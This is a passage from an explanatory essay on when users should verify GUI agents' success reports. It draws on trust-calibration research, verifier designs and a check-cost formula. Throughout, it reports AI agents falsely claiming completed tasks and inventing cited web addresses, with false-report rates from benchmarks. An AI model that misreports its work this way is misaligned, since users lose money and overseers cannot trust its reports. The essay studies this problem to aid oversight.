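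When an outside web agent provides no receipts, NabaOS instead reopens the pages the agent cited. In the test, this caught 78.4% of invented web addresses. A reopened page is weaker evidence than a receipt of what the agent saw, because a price may have changed since or the page may require the user's login.

### What is left for the user

Software can't check a preference that the user never stated. If the agent books entry for 4 p.m., the database, screenshots and receipt can all show the same valid order even though the user wanted to go in the morning.

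The Universal Verifier handles such gaps with defaults based on what a reasonable user would accept. For example, it accepts a restaurant booking on any site unless the user says otherwise, and it accepts $5.95 becoming $6, but it counts an unrequested warranty as a failure. These defaults are sensible, but a user with a voucher for one booking site would object to a booking on another. TaskVM has users write down what must not change, but someone who has never come across a pre-ticked membership box may not think to forbid one.

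Facts that the agent never looked up are also hard for software to detect. The Universal Verifier penalises an agent for skipping something that is commonly known to exist, like the second division of a hockey conference. It might catch the omission of the aquarium's resident prices if its underlying model has learned that aquariums often have them, or if a screenshot shows the unticked box. But it accepts "there is no online booking" when no screenshot suggests otherwise and online booking wouldn't be expected. It would also miss a little-known reseller with $15 tickets.

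Receipts don't solve this problem either, since they can show which pages the agent opened, but not which ones it should have opened.

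## How far should a user trust a report of success?

Neither people nor software catch every false report, so a user who reads "I bought your tickets" has to decide whether to rely on it or check that the order exists. Trust is *well calibrated* if the user relies on reports about as much as their accuracy in that kind of task warrants. If 96 in 100 completion reports for museum bookings are true, a well-calibrated user expects about four to be false. They may still not check a particular booking, because checking takes time.

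In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people rely on machines, Lee and See distinguish calibration from two other properties of trust. *Resolution* is how precisely trust tracks differences in what the machine can do. A user who trusts an agent's report on a search of 40 shops as much as its report on a simple purchase has poor resolution. *Functional specificity* is how far trust applies to particular functions instead of the whole system. For a final report, this could mean believing that the agent bought a ticket but doubting that it found the cheapest one.

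### Overreliance and needless rechecking

Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities *overtrust*, and trust that falls short of them *distrust*. As an example of people relying on a machine too much, they describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene. As an example of people relying on one too little, they describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. With GUI agents, overtrust leads users to rely on the agent too much, and distrust leads them to recheck results that are almost certainly right.

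Overreliance is hard to avoid when a machine usually works. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring effectively once a system has run acceptably for a long time. Making them write a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge advised designers to make automatic systems fail obviously, but a GUI agent that reports success after a failure makes the failure harder to notice.

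*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, finds that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Users of GUI agents often have competing tasks, because many of them use an agent so that they can do something else while it runs.

This research is mostly about people who supervise a continuous process, such as a flight or a chemical plant. The half-hour limit matters less to people who read a report after the run. The effect of repeated success probably applies to them too, since users of generative AI also describe checking less after repeated good results.

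Rechecking everything can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

### When a check pays

A user can compare the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let

- p be the chance that the report is false,
- d be the chance that the check finds the error if there is one,
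- L be the loss the user avoids by finding it, and
- c be the cost of the check.

Checking pays when

p × d × L > c.

In the earlier worked example, about 4% of the agent's completion claims are false. A user who checks a claim is assumed to catch 54% of errors, the rate reconstructed from the third Magentic-UI study. The check takes four minutes, roughly how long participants in that study needed to catch an error, and costs $2 if the user's time is worth $30 an hour. If a false report would cost the user $200, the expected saving is 0.04 × 0.54 × $200 = $4.32, so the check is worth making. If it would cost $20, the expected saving is $0.43, and the user does better on average by accepting the report. Checking breaks even when a false report would cost about $93.

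A user who skips a $2 check on a $20 task because checking would cost more than the expected loss is accepting a known risk. This isn't overreliance on the agent, even if the report turns out to be false.

The 4% in the example belongs to an invented agent that succeeds in 95% of its tasks. The 54% comes from only 24 judgments of answers to questions, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 72%. Anywhere in that range, the check is worthwhile on the $200 task but not on the $20 one. The share of success reports that are false matters more. If it were 19%, as estimated for the agent in *CURA*, a check would be worthwhile when the possible loss is above about $19. At ParaGUI's 51%, that threshold would fall to about $7.

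The rule also leaves out false alarms. In the Magentic-UI study, participants using the ordinary trace seem to have rejected 2 of 24 correct outputs. At that rate, if 96% of reports were true, users would reject a good result in about 8% of checks and catch a bad one in only about 2%. If each false alarm cost $10 in repeated work, false alarms would add an average of $0.80 to the cost of each check. Checking would still be worthwhile for the $200 task, but by a smaller margin.

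Finally, a check can be worth doing and still leave a lot of risk. If it catches 54% of false reports and raises no false alarms, about 1.9% of the reports that pass are still false. When an error could cause a loss the user couldn't bear, that may be a reason to do the task by hand.

### Irreversible actions, repeated errors and unknown rates

L is the loss the check *prevents*, which may be much less than the loss the error causes. If the agent buys a non-refundable $200 ticket for the wrong day, checking the final report finds the error but recovers nothing, so the user should check the date before approving the payment. The user can't check whether the order went through until afterwards, and that check is worth more the sooner it happens. If the museum has no order, the user can buy tickets again on Tuesday, but perhaps not on the Saturday morning of the visit.

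Small errors add up if the agent repeats them. Suppose a mistake in a weekly grocery order costs $20 and each check costs $2. If the mistakes are independent, checking all 52 orders costs $104 and saves about $22 on average, so it isn't worthwhile. But if there is a 4% chance that the agent has misunderstood the order from the start and will add the same unwanted $20 item every week, checking the first order before paying can prevent a loss of $1,040. That single $2 check has the same expected saving of about $22. It is therefore better to check the first run of a recurring task carefully, then check again after the agent or the website changes.

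Users rarely know how often their agent's reports are false, and their own experience is a weak guide. Suppose a user who catches 54% of false reports checks 20 reports and finds none false. At 95% confidence, up to about 26% of the agent's reports could still be false. To rule out a rate of 4% at the same confidence, the user would have to check 138 reports without finding a false one, and an update to the agent could make the earlier checks obsolete before then.

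A user can decide whether to check a report without knowing the exact rate of false ones. For a $200 loss, the four-minute check is worthwhile if more than about one report in 54 is false. For a $20 loss, the threshold is about one in five. Given the share of reports that were false in benchmarks of GUI agents, a user with no better information has good reason to check the $200 task. Whether to check the $20 task depends on how much easier it is than the benchmark tasks.

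### Does taking part improve a user's judgment?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people who help plan a task judge the result better, using 248 participants recruited online. Their agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and called simulated software tools instead of operating a GUI. It wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out. One group could edit the plans, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

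The table shows the fourth group, 63 people who watched the agent work but could not change anything. The percentages of people who trusted each plan are derived from the published calibration scores.

| Task | Was the plan right? | Trusted the plan to give a correct outcome | Outcome was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | No | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No | 79% | 78% |
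| Book a TV repair | No | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Yes | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Yes | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Yes | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. Trust therefore had very poor resolution, Lee and See's term for how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. The trip plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. More than half of this group trusted a wrong itinerary even after seeing the result.

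Involvement didn't help people judge the agent's plans or results. He and colleagues count trust as calibrated if a person trusts a correct plan or result, or distrusts a wrong one. In all four groups, 50–51% of judgments about plans and 64–66% of judgments about results were calibrated. People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Those who took part in planning or execution were also less confident about that stage.

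The measure for plans is flawed because it lowers people's scores for trusting the credit card plan, which usually led to the right outcome, and raises them for trusting the trip plan, which rarely did. The scores for results don't have this flaw, and they also show no benefit from involvement.

Involving users raised the success rate on one task and lowered it on another. When people could correct the agent's actions, the success rate for the trip rose from 6% to 23%. When they could edit the plan for the alarms, which was already right, the success rate fell from 95% to 75%. This is another form of the harm from false alarms in the previous calculation, since people sometimes change things that are already correct. Participants earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, so people spending their own money might take more care.

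### How developers decide what to check

Experienced users check an agent's work more carefully when more is at stake, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The study is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. They used coding agents, not GUI agents, and 12 of them worked at the same technology company as the researchers. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

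Most of the users studied rarely watched an agent while it worked. Instead, they restricted what it could do and agreed on a plan with it beforehand, then reviewed the output afterward. To keep the review manageable, they skimmed or relied on the plan or test results. The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can inspect everything a fast agent produces.

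One shortcut is harder to defend. Some developers trusted the agent *more* when they knew less about the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Under the rule, a reviewer who doesn't know the subject has a low d, so their check helps little, while the loss from an error is as large as before. The sensible response is to ask someone who knows the subject, or to keep the agent away from tasks where an error would do serious harm.

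Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident in the result when they agreed. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Two GUI agents that both overlook the aquarium's checkbox for residents will report the same wrong saving.

Corrections also create more checking. Developers found that they had to review the whole output again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else. A user who tells an agent to move the museum booking from Sunday to Saturday should also check the number of tickets again.

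The interviews show how developers say they work, but not how many errors they miss with each shortcut, so the interviews can't establish whether these developers check too little.

### What providers advise, and who bears the loss

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* lists safeguards such as confirmation requests and watch mode, but warns that they don't eliminate all risks and that it remains important to monitor the agent. The page also explains how to manage scheduled tasks, which may well run when nobody is watching. A user who schedules a task needs some other check, such as looking afterwards at the order the agent was asked to place.

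Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, has a similar watch requirement. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, users can also run the agent while logged out of their accounts, which restricts what it can see and do in their name. This reduces the loss if one of the agent's reports is wrong, but it doesn't make the reports more accurate.

This advice may already be changing. Spur, a software vendor, reports that ChatGPT Work has replaced ChatGPT's agent mode, and that OpenAI suggests including review criteria with each request. For the museum errand, one could be "show me the order page with the date and the total". Anthropic and Google set their own rules for their browser agents, so OpenAI's safeguards and advice may not apply to them.

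L should include only the part of the loss that the user would bear. If the museum refunds $40 of a mistaken $46 order, L is $6 plus the trouble of claiming the refund. The provider's terms, the shop's refund policy and the bank's rules on disputed payments can each change how much of the loss falls on the user. Users are safer to assume that they are liable for the agent's errors unless they have found a written promise to the contrary.

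### Can checking cancel the time saved?

If users have to check every report carefully, there may be little point in using the agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that when the evidence is cumbersome, users either check less or spend longer checking than the task would have taken them. For example, if buying the museum tickets by hand takes five minutes, a user who spends one minute writing the request and four minutes reading the trace has saved no time.

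Users can choose tasks whose results are quick to check. Developers do this when they break a large job into small pieces that they can test separately. The museum errand is also quick to check, because the user can ignore the trace and open the order. If this takes 30 seconds and catches 90% of the errors that matter, it costs $0.25 of the user's time and saves an average of $1.66 on a $46 purchase. Reading the trace for four minutes costs $2 and saves an average of $0.99.

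Users can also check some long results quickly by sampling. If half of the 50 email addresses in a table are invented, ten rows picked at random will almost certainly include some of them. If only five are invented, ten rows will include at least one about 69% of the time. Sampling works only if the user can recognise a wrong address when they look it up, and it won't reveal people the agent left out.

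That last limit is serious because it affects the work people most want to hand over. In the first Magentic-UI study, nine of the twelve participants expected to use such an agent to gather information, by far the most common answer. One of them noted that such work would be hard to verify at scale.

For tasks like these, the agent saves time mainly when the user can tolerate an error. A list that leaves out some tuna recipes does the cook no harm, but one that leaves out medicines that interact with a prescription could be dangerous, and it would take at least as long to check.
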